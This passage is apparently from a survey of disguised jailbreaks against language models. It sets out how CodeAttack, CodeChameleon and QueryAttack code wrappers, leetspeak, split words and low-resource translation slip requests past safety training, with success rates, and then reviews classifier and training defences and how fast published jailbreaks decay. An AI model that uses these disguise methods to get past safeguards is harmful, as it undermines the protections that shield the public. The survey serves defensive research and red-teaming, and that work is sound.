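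Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *CodeAttack*, turned the whole request into a programming exercise. The attacker places the words in a data structure and leaves parts of the surrounding program blank. To finish it, the model has to reassemble the words into a task and then fill a list with the steps for carrying out that task. Each word remains in ordinary English. What changes is the arrangement, and the researchers compared three:

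- In a string, the request stays whole, as in "Will it rain tomorrow".
- In a queue, the program adds the words one at a time in their normal order.
- In a stack, it adds them in reverse, starting with "tomorrow". A stack returns the last item first, so the original order comes back when the program empties it.

They sent all 520 AdvBench requests to eight models, once each, with GPT-4 as the judge. Some of the results were as follows.

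| Model | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Average of all eight | 51% | 68% | 78% |

The paper claims that CodeAttack gets past every model's safeguards more than 80% of the time. This is true, to within about a point, only if one picks the best arrangement for each model. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety training generalises less well the further a prompt departs from natural language, and the results for GPT-4 and Claude 2 fit that conclusion. Smaller models sometimes treated the first word in the stack as the whole task, which explains why Llama 2 did worse on stacks than on queues.

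The researchers also suggest that safety training generalises poorly to rarer programming languages. With the request in a string, Claude 2's rate rose from 24% in Python to 74% in Go, which has far less code in public collections. But it also rose to 72% in C++, which they class as popular, so rarity can't account for most of the increase. Rarity fits GPT-4's results better, where the rates were 12% in Python, 16% in C++ and 40% in Go.

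#### Why completing code can distract from its content

In a code wrapper, the attacker asks the model to finish a function that handles the harmful question as data, instead of asking the question directly. A model trained on large amounts of code has learned to continue unfinished programs correctly, and a refusal is rarely a correct continuation. The model's tendency to refuse then competes with its tendency to complete the code. A similar conflict arises when an attacker dictates a compliant first sentence for the model's reply.

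Ren and colleagues tested this idea by adding an ordinary sorting program, unrelated to the request, to the front of their prompts. The addition raised the success rate from 32% to 42% on GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude 2, but the rate for plain-text requests stayed at zero. Each rate is based on 50 requests, so the increases amount to five and nine extra successes.

In another comparison, the models also behaved safely less often when the prompt looked more like a real program. When the researchers described the decoding step in a comment (a note inside a program for human readers) instead of a function, GPT-4's rate for strings fell from 12% to 2% and Claude 2's from 24% to 2%. Both models tended to replace the harmful task with a harmless one, such as a list of healthy eating habits. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not look inside the models.

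#### Supplying the decoder

A classical cipher fails on a model that can't decode it. *CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by scrambling the request with its own rule and including the code that reverses it. One of its four rules separates words in odd and even positions, so "Will it rain in Paris tomorrow" might become "Will rain Paris it in tomorrow". The others sort the words by length, reverse their order, or store them in a branching structure. The prompt also forbids typical refusals, so it combines a disguise with refusal suppression.

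The model reads the decoding function rather than running it as code, and works out the original request as it writes, usually well enough to get the gist. In tests on Llama 2 models, the restored request matched the original word for word in at most 14% of cases, but GPT-4 judged that it had the same aim in 86% to 97%. Removing the decoding function lowered the success rate by 30.5 to 47 percentage points on three models.

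CodeChameleon had an average success rate of 77.5% across seven models on 820 requests, and reached 86.6% on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. Its success rate was only 65% to 69% on the Vicuna models, which Lv and colleagues attribute to the models' weaker coding skills. But three automated attacks each succeeded more than 90% of the time on both Vicuna versions tested.

Lv and colleagues designed the attack around the hypothesis that a safety-trained model checks a request's intent before answering it. As evidence, they forced Llama 2 models to begin their replies with an agreeable phrase, and the models then answered 88% to 99% of unscrambled harmful requests. This result fits the hypothesis, but competing objectives would explain it equally well, because an agreeable opening makes a refusal unlikely whether or not the model has checked the intent.

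#### Requests as database queries

Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Making Them a Malicious Database*, treat the model as if it were a database. Their method, QueryAttack, divides a request into the thing wanted, its subject and a harmless-sounding place to look for it, and then arranges these parts as a query. A programmer looking up the weather might write:

`SELECT forecast FROM almanac WHERE city = 'Paris'`

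All the important words stay visible. The model has to understand the query format, but it doesn't have to decode any letters, and it answers in ordinary prose. The attacker also gives the model worked examples and presents the conversation as educational.

Zou and colleagues wrote queries in the style of nine computer languages and formats. Only replies that GPT-4 gave the highest harm rating counted as successes, although the researchers removed disclaimers before it rated them. On the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, the best single style succeeded on 82% of the AdvBench requests, and at least one style succeeded on 94%. On OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, at least one style succeeded on 50% of 50 requests.

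The researchers also measured which parts of a prompt pushed a model towards beginning with "Sure" or "Sorry". In the plain version of one harmful request, the dangerous phrase pushed strongly towards "Sorry". In the query version, more of the influence came from the surrounding query words, which favoured "Sure". This is only one illustrated example, but it fits the idea that a prompt's structure can outweigh its content.

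#### What code wrappers leave behind

Programmers routinely send code to models, so code alone is a poor warning sign. A defender can look for more specific oddities, such as fragments that join into a sentence, a function whose only purpose is to put words in order, or a query to a database that doesn't exist. General defences did little against CodeAttack. OpenAI's moderation tool, applied to the models' answers, lowered the attack's success rate by at most 8 percentage points on five models, and paraphrasing the prompts lowered it by at most 12. CodeChameleon was easier to spot, at least for Meta's PromptGuard filter.

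Zou and colleagues found that QueryAttack succeeded less often when the model restated the query in ordinary language before answering. On 50 requests, the success rate fell from 92% to 28% on GPT-4, but only from 82% to 76% on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 could evidently recognise many of these requests as harmful after putting them into plain words.

### Changes to individual words

#### Leetspeak and misspellings

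In leetspeak, "weather" might become "w34th3r". To read it, a model only has to cope with bad spelling, which it learns from typing errors in its pretraining text. Kang and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT even corrected such errors in its replies. In their 25 scenarios, simple misspellings and synonyms got past OpenAI's defences every time, including in the 12 where the undisguised request had failed.

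Leetspeak defeats a filter that searches for exact words, but it is easy to see and to undo with a table of substitutions. It also breaks words into short tokens, and Zychlinski and Kainan's method detected it about as reliably as it detected Base64.

#### Split words

An attacker can also put spaces or punctuation between letters, as in "r.a.i.n", and the model has to rejoin them. This leaves a run of single characters, which software can join before a filter checks the text. The disguise can backfire, as it did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

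#### Translation into rarely trained languages

Translation changes every word of a request but leaves it readable to anyone who knows the language. It works as a disguise only because safety training contains few examples in that language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to put the 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English. Human annotators then sorted the replies.

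| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

At least one of the four rarer languages worked on 79% of the requests. At least one of Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew worked on 22%, and at least one of Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi worked on 11%.

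The unclear replies again suggest that GPT-4's reading ability was limited. If every unclear reply means that GPT-4 failed to understand the request, it understood only a third of the Hmong requests but answered 86% of those. By the same calculation, it answered 76% of the Zulu requests it understood and 47% of the Guarani ones. Hmong therefore had a lower success rate than Zulu, even though GPT-4 refused Hmong requests less often. These percentages are rough because poor machine translation may also have contributed to the unclear replies.

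Software can easily identify most languages, but a developer who treats Zulu as a sign of an attack shuts out people who speak it. Yong and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages. It is safer to translate the request and check the translation, or to include more languages in safety training.

### The published results compared

The success rates from 2023 and 2024 describe models that developers have since replaced, and some had changed within months. For example, Yong and colleagues found that Base64 worked on 0.19% of requests to the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found translation alone mostly ineffective.

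The figures are also a poor guide to which disguise was strongest, because the researchers used different models, requests and judges. For example, Lv and colleagues measured CipherChat's success rate at 57.6% on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, while Ren and colleagues measured its SelfCipher version at 19% on the same snapshot.

Judges' results can differ just as widely on a single set of replies. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent seven small open models a mixture of Base64, ROT13, leetspeak, split words and other disguises. Their AI judge rated 62.3% of the replies as at least partly harmful, but only 7.1% as fully harmful. Nobody has validated this judge against human labels. A simpler judge searched all the study's replies for refusal phrases, but it matched only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least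 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful jailbreaks.

| Family | Disguise | Ability required | Visible trace | Original result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings and ciphers | CipherChat | Knowing the scheme or learning it from the prompt | Many short tokens | 2023, Yuan and colleagues: 23.7% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% on GPT-4, using ASCII |
| ASCII art | ArtPrompt | Reading shapes across lines, or guessing from context | Blocks of repeated symbols | 2024, Jiang and colleagues: average of 52% on five models, any font |
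| Code wrappers | Split strings | Joining text and following steps | Fragments that form a sentence | 2023, Kang and colleagues: 11 of the 12 scenarios that failed undisguised |
| Code wrappers | CodeAttack | Following data structures and completing code | Words loaded one by one | 2024, Ren and colleagues: average of 78% on eight models, using stacks |
| Code wrappers | CodeChameleon | Following a decoding function | Scrambled words beside code that reorders them | 2024, Lv and colleagues: average of 77.5% on seven models |
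| Code wrappers | QueryAttack | Understanding a query format | A query with no real database | 2025, Zou and colleagues: 82% on GPT-4 with the best style, 94% with any style |
| Word changes | Misspellings and synonyms | Coping with altered wording | Misspelt words; synonyms leave little trace | 2023, Kang and colleagues: all 12 scenarios that failed undisguised |
| Word changes | Translation | Understanding a rarely trained language | The language itself | 2023, Yong and colleagues: 79% on GPT-4, any of four languages |

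## How do model, policy and platform changes break a disguise?

A disguised request fails if any one stage stops it. With an input and an output classifier added, the earlier rough calculation becomes

success rate = P(passes the input classifier) × P(model decodes it) × P(model answers) × P(answer passes the output classifier),

where each probability assumes that the attack got through the earlier stages. If each is 80%, the disguise works on 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of requests. Suppose the developer then improves only the output classifier, so that just 5% of the answers get past it. The success rate drops to 0.8³ × 0.05, or about 2.6%. An attacker who noticed this could ask for the answer in another form, but a static attack stays as it was, so one change at one stage can be enough to end it.

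### Changes to the model

The most direct fix is to include disguised requests in safety training. A developer takes requests that the model already refuses, converts them into Base64 or translates them into Zulu, and trains the model to refuse these versions too. The model no longer has to generalise from plain English to those disguises.

Some models treat harmful text differently when they decode it. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) asked models to decrypt passages and checked how often the result matched the original exactly. On easy ciphers, Claude's average score was 0.71 for harmless text and 0.46 for harmful instructions, while GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.06. The paper interprets Claude's lower score as refusal at the wrong moment. Decoding a sentence is different from acting on it, and a moderator may need to know what a coded message means.

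#### Reasoning about written rules

Ordinary safety training gives a model examples and leaves it to infer the rule behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the rules themselves. OpenAI used it on its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they reply. The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
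2. It places the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, sends the model requests, and collects reasoning and answers that refer to those rules.
3. It removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining text, so that the model learns to recall and apply them unaided.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with scores from a second model that has access to the rules.

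Suppose the imaginary weather-refusing model has a rule against forecasts, and a user sends "Jvyy vg enva gbzbeebj?" In its chain of thought, the model decodes this ROT13 text as "Will it rain tomorrow?" and cites the rule, then refuses. OpenAI published an example in which o1 did this with a request that was actually prohibited. The user had told o1 not to print the decoded message. o1 decoded the message without printing it, noted that the user seemed to be tricking it, and checked the policy before refusing.

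In 2023, Wei and colleagues expected that better decoding would make models vulnerable to more disguises. But it can also help the defence, because once the model has reversed a disguise, the rule applies to the same sentence whichever cipher the attacker chose.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. But the ROT13 exchange is a single example. Reasoning about rules works only if the model recognises what the user is asking for, and QueryAttack, which hides no words, still often bypassed o1's safeguards.

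Other researchers have adapted the method. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the SafeChain and STAR-1 projects built training sets that pair harmful requests with detailed reasoning and clear refusals. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a stronger reasoning model writes the training examples for a weaker one. Larger teacher models produced fewer harmful examples, but the paper traces the trained model's unsafe behaviour to the base model it started from.

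OpenAI's later approach judges the answer more than the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) argues that refusal training is brittle because it depends on a prompt's apparent intent, and users can conceal their real intent. Safe-completion training instead rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the rules. In principle this works well against disguises, because disguising a question doesn't change what information the answer gives. The paper reports better safety on dual-use requests, whose answers could serve good or bad ends, and about the same safety as before on openly malicious ones.

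### Changes to the classifiers

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues observe that a deployed model's safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks, and that a developer can update a separate classifier far more frequently.

#### Decoding before checking

If a classifier can't read Base64, ordinary software can decode the text first. For less standard disguises, a developer can ask a language model to restate the request in plain words. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a defence for models that accept images as well as text. The protected model transcribes any writing in an image, then restates the request in one or two sentences without answering it. A safeguard classifier checks the restatement, and if it passes, the model answers the original input.

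In one study, researchers put 100 harmful requests into eleven disguises, five using text and six using images, and tried five classifiers on two models. Text-only classifiers blocked none of the requests hidden in images, because the writing in the images never reached them. Transcribing that writing raised the share blocked to between 67% and 90%.

Requests hidden in code were harder for the classifiers to catch. On average, they blocked 97.4% of requests in plain words but only 43.4% of the same requests inside CodeAttack's wrapper. After decoding, they blocked only 18% to 27%. Decoding restates the request, which can remove what made it recognisable. In the image tests, transcripts kept 79.6% of the original request's content words, while the decoded versions kept 39.6%.

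Real attackers can also choose their disguise. *Blind, Not Weak* therefore counts a request as broken if any of the eleven works on it:

combined success rate = (number of requests that at least one disguise broke) ÷ (number of requests).

If ten disguises each work on a different one of ten weather questions, each has a success rate of 10%, but an attacker who tries all ten has a combined rate of 100%. With the best classifier and no decoding, the combined rates were 66% on the first model and 82% on the second, although a single disguise averaged 17% to 20%. With decoding, the best combined rates were 68% and 70%. Decoding blocked many individual disguises, but an attacker who tried all eleven did about as well on the first model as without it.

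Checking the text both before and after decoding lowered the combined rate to between 43% and 69%. But most classifiers then caused 83% to 91% of harmless requests to be refused. Those requests came from a benchmark of questions that look harmful, so everyday users would see fewer refusals. Still, none of the main configurations kept attack success at or below 40% while refusing fewer than 70% of the benchmark questions.

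The increase in blocked harmless requests depended heavily on the classifier. Giving LlamaGuard-3 transcriptions of the images raised the share of attacks it blocked by 70 percentage points and the share of harmless requests it blocked by 9 points. For WildGuard, the increases were 84 and 69 points.

#### Training on synthetic disguises

A classifier can also learn to recognise disguised text directly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks, which each work on nearly all prohibited requests in a domain. The researchers focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

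The system starts from a constitution, which lists permitted and prohibited kinds of content in ordinary language. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. The developers then translate them, paraphrase them and apply known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Harmful and harmless questions both keep their labels when translated into Portuguese, so the classifier learns that the language makes no difference.

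One classifier checks the input and another checks the answer. The input classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a coded conversation, since the output classifier might not understand the code. The output classifier estimates, at each token, whether the full answer will be harmful, and stops the reply if its estimate passes a threshold. Later in its training, the score for an unfinished answer becomes the highest estimate so far:

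sₜ = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ).

This matches how the system works in use, because it can't resume a reply it has stopped, even if the later words would have been harmless.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 actively took part, for more than 3,000 hours in total. They tried encodings, text inside images, role play and gradual persuasion. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The strongest reports mostly relied on rewording the questions to sound innocent or on producing very long answers that the automated judge scored highly. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so Anthropic could not have offered it as a product.

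The researchers then built a version for chemical weapons that needed less computing power, with a longer list of permitted topics and recalibrated thresholds. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from its training. Anthropic reports that it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on a sample of Claude.ai conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing power needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. Adding more kinds of transformation to the training data generally improved the classifiers, which suggests that they learned something broader than a list of disguises. However, the test replayed a fixed set of attacks, and nobody revised the ones that failed.

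Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different layers of protection. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. An input classifier brought it down to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%. The 16% rate was low probably because participants had already reworded the questions to get past the classifiers.

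#### Checking the answer together with the question

Further testing showed that this design was vulnerable to two kinds of attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a reconstruction attack. The attacker scatters pieces of a question through a larger text, such as a program, and tells the model to assemble them. In the second, output obfuscation, the model disguises its answer. An attacker might tell the imaginary weather model to call rain "confetti". The output classifier then receives "Expect heavy confetti by noon", which looks harmless without the question.

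Anthropic's researchers therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer as it is generated, together with the question. It used about 50% more compute than the previous system. They made up for this increase by screening all traffic with a small classifier and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger one.

The final system uses a probe for the first check. Since the model computes its internal states anyway, reading them costs almost nothing. At each token, the probe calculates

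P(harmful) = σ(Wᵀψ + b),

where ψ is a list of numbers describing those states, W and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combined the two scores, before converting them into probabilities, as

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

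The combination worked better than either part alone, partly because the two tended to make different mistakes.

Red teamers tried to get each version to answer eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per thousand attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
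|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear, as Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1%. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the earliest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but if the attempts were independent, one or none would be found about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

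Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against the newer implementation of the earlier design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic says a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak. This was presumably a separate round from the one in the 2025 paper, which reports none.

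### Repairing a filter after an attack appears

Developers don't have to anticipate every disguise if they can react quickly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a filter could learn from a handful of successful attacks. The method assumes that the developer can detect a jailbreak afterwards by reviewing the model's answers. A language model then writes many variants of the attack with different requests inside, a step called proliferation. Given one weather question in a Caesar cipher, for example, it would try to write many other questions in the same cipher. The developer then retrains the input filter on these variants and on harmless prompts.

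The researchers used six kinds of attack on three models, with a filter called Llama Guard 2, and generated 1,000 variants of each kind. They tested the filter on new examples of the same attacks and on altered versions it hadn't been trained on. For the cipher attack, they trained the filter on the Caesar cipher and ASCII numbers, then tested it on Morse code. For an attack that builds up over several messages, the altered version put every message in leetspeak or Base64.

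Retraining the filter after one example of each attack cut the average success rate by 99.6% for the familiar versions and 93.6% for the altered ones. Much of this reduction came from training on the variants. Across both test sets, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and 1.3% of the time when it trained with all the variants.

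Peng and colleagues compared this with four simpler defences. One used regular expressions, which are patterns that software matches against text. It stopped most familiar attacks after a single example but was much less effective against the altered versions. A pattern written for one wrapper can easily miss another with the same purpose.

The results for altered attacks are encouraging, but researchers chose those alterations in advance. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the repair worked might design an attack to exploit it. They also consider fast repair less suitable where a single harmful answer could do great damage, because an attack has to succeed before the filter can learn from it.

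Some of the generated cipher examples were also faulty, including one that decoded to a muddled request different from the intended one. A filter could still learn from such an example to treat messages full of numbers as suspicious, and block them without decoding them. The tests of harmless prompts might not reveal this, because they used ordinary chatbot conversations, where ciphers are presumably rare.

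#### Keeping up with gradual change

A filter that nobody updates becomes less effective as attackers change their wording. Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

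They then retrained the detector every week, using its own classifications of the previous week's prompts as labels. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while the unchanged one caught 95.8%. Retraining on human labels every week did no better. But the method needs enough human-labelled data at the start. When the researchers labelled only one week of data instead of a month, and set the threshold to flag 0.3% of harmless prompts, the detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when retrained on its own labels and 99.8% when retrained on human labels.

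Self-labelling works only while new attacks resemble old ones. When the researchers tried two machine-generated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers. For these attacks they built a separate monitor, which takes a prompt that produced a harmful answer and replaces the request with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category. If the answers cover at least five categories of harm, the monitor flags the prompt. Because it tests what a prompt does instead of what it looks like, it caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts.

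The slow drift may partly reflect how the researchers built the dataset. They sampled about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 prompts on a sharing site, according to popularity, so the same wrappers recur often. The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector, so it represents people who copy published jailbreaks better than people trying to beat a particular filter.

### Rules, versions and accounts

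Product decisions can also stop a disguise from working. A developer might prohibit a topic it used to allow and train its models and classifiers accordingly. With Constitutional Classifiers, the developer edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains. Sharma and colleagues replaced their original constitution with one for chemical weapons between their two experiments. A model trained by deliberative alignment also needs more training when the rules change, because it recalls them from training instead of looking them up. Rules can also become looser. If the imaginary developer decides to allow forecasts, its model will answer a weather question whether or not it is disguised.

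A new model version can stop an attack from working even if the developer adds no new rule. Software often calls a model by a general name, which the developer can redirect from one snapshot to the next. The attacker's program then sends the same text to a different model, which has different safety training and may be better or worse at reading the disguise. Requesting a dated snapshot avoids this until the developer retires it. After that, nobody can repeat the original test through the developer's service to check the published result.

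Some attacks depend on a feature of the interface. For example, some interfaces let a user write the beginning of the model's reply, which is a more forceful form of prefix injection. Peng and colleagues used this technique to make a model write jailbreak variants for their experiment. If a developer removes the feature, attackers can no longer send the attack in that form, although the model may still be just as likely to comply when its reply starts with agreement.

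An account ban removes the attacker but not the disguise, which someone else can still use. Bans matter more against people who need many attempts, because testing one disguise after another is likely to produce the kind of pattern that OpenAI's automated systems scan for across conversations.

Through bug bounties, developers learn of attacks before they spread. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report on its prototype classifiers and paid out $95,000 in total. A developer can use a working disguise reported this way as a training example, and can use proliferation to generate a thousand similar examples from it.

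One report to that programme seemed to describe a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's investigation found that the classifier had detected the harmful answers, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after detection. Fixing the error would end the attack without changing the model, the classifier or the rules.

### Deliberate patches and accidental breakage

A patch is a change a developer makes to stop an attack. OpenAI probably made one when it blocked the exact prompts that Kang and colleagues had used. Other changes stop attacks by accident. For example, a jailbreak might fail because a company switched to a cheaper model that can't read ROT13, or shortened the system prompt to save money.

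Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether a disguised request succeeds. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi, 2026) describes attempts to make seven models reveal 46 confidential system prompts that the models protected when asked directly. Requests for the same text in a structured format, of the kind used for software settings, often succeeded more than 90% of the time. Adding a single word to the request could change the success rate substantially.

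Sahu and colleagues then had a reasoning model rewrite the system prompts. The new prompts leaked much less often, even though they contained no rule against any particular attack. Keeping a system prompt secret is a different task from refusing a harmful request, so the size of the effect may differ for refusals. But the study shows that a company could strengthen or weaken its protection against an encoding while editing a prompt for some other reason.

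An outsider can narrow down the cause by sending a harmless question and a prohibited one in the same disguise.

| Result after the change | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The model answers the harmless question and refuses the prohibited one | Safety training or a classifier now covers the disguise |
| The product refuses both | Something is blocking the form, whatever it contains |
| The model garbles both | The model can't decode the disguise |
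| The interface rejects both with an error | The developer has withdrawn a feature or a snapshot |

We can't tell from any of these results whether the developer meant to stop the attack. Even the first could come from general improvements in training. This matters because a later update could undo an accidental fix without anyone noticing, whereas a developer who patched the attack deliberately can keep it as a test and run it on each new version.

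### Harmless encoded text and weaker filters

People have ordinary reasons to send encoded text, such as reading an error message or solving a puzzle. Defences that block text because it is encoded, whatever it says, block these requests too, and the usual tests hardly measure this. In the homoglyph study described earlier, Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers measure over-refusal on ordinary text and test encodings with harmful requests. Neither kind of test includes harmless encoded text.

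A classifier can block encoded text often and still have a low refusal rate on real traffic. If one conversation in 5,000 contained encoded text, a classifier that blocked all of them would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Anthropic's figure of 0.05% shows that its system rarely affects the average user, but not how it affects someone who works with encoded data all day.

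Developers also have a financial reason to use weaker filters than the models they guard. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust, but the check adds to the cost of every request. Their second system used Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which falls short of the parity between filter and model that Wei and colleagues proposed. Probes narrow that gap inexpensively, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than separate classifiers did.

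## How long do published disguises keep working?

Most published attacks that researchers have retried on newer commercial models lost much of their effect within about a year, and one lost more than half in three months. A few still worked after several updates. An attack that works on a downloaded model will keep working for as long as someone keeps that copy of the model.

The evidence is much better for role-play prompts than for encodings, because most of the prompts people shared used role play. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreaks. About 97% involved some kind of pretending, such as playing a character. Only 6% shifted the model's attention to a different task, and that group includes continuing a story as well as translating text and running a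 program.

A role-play prompt leaves the request in plain English, so it isn't a disguise in the sense used here. If a role-play prompt stops working, we can't infer that Base64 has stopped working too. But people copy both kinds of attack unchanged from one model to the next, and role-play prompts show most clearly how model updates affect a static attack.

### Role-play prompts in 2023

For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou wrote 100 questions that a model should not answer directly. They sent the questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, first plainly and then inside a prompt called AIM, which tells a story and asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. AIM had the most votes of any prompt on JailbreakChat. The researchers labelled every reply by hand.

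| Model | Snapshot | Answered when asked plainly | Answered inside AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | June 2023 | 8% | 96% |

The AIM jailbreak became much less effective on GPT-4 but hardly changed on GPT-3.5, although OpenAI updated both models in the same months. It still worked on GPT-4, where the June snapshot answered six times as many questions with AIM as without it.

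Chen and colleagues think OpenAI probably added a stronger safety layer to GPT-4 in June, but another of their results suggests that part of the decline could have been accidental. When they told GPT-4 not to apologise or mention being an AI model in its answers to sensitive questions, the March snapshot followed the instruction 74% of the time and the June snapshot 19%. Role-play prompts often rely on such instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely may be less vulnerable to them even without new safety training. The researchers didn't test this explanation on AIM.

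A larger study, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found a sharper change later that year. The researchers gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped similar prompts and tested prompts from the 11 major groups on three snapshots of GPT-3.5.

| Snapshot | Plain questions | Average prompt | Best prompt |
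|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

On the November snapshot, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. The success rate for plain questions didn't change. (It was high throughout because the test included requests for legal opinions and political lobbying, which the models usually answered.) OpenAI therefore seems to have changed how the model responded to the jailbreak prompts, rather than making it refuse more topics.

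Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as the result of 1 + 1, inside the prompts that had stopped working. The model refused those as well, so something was blocking the prompts because of their form, whatever question they contained. The researchers suspect a safeguard that OpenAI had not announced. By November, a user who copied one of these prompts was on average a quarter as likely to get an answer as one who simply asked the question.

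This safeguard was sensitive to wording. When the researchers added typing errors to 5% of the words, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8%, and the best prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to 77.8%. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised the average to 34.4%. The researchers appear to have kept rewriting each prompt until a version beat the original, usually within ten tries, so chance explains some of the increase. Still, the increases are large enough to suggest that the safeguard was better at recognising familiar text than the tactic behind it.

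Shen and colleagues also tested 129 prompts sampled from the smaller groups. The prompts' average success rate fell from 61.4% in June to 16.2% in November, but three of them, two from Discord and one from the website FlowGPT, still succeeded more than 80% of the time without being rewritten. Perhaps their obscurity protected them, because a developer looking for prompts to block would probably start with the popular ones.

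### Fixed prompts and fresh rewordings

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) tested the same three snapshots of GPT-3.5 on 390 questions from Shen and colleagues' work, pairing each question with 24 of their collected prompts. The share of questions that the model answered with at least one prompt fell from 77.2% in the March snapshot to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November.

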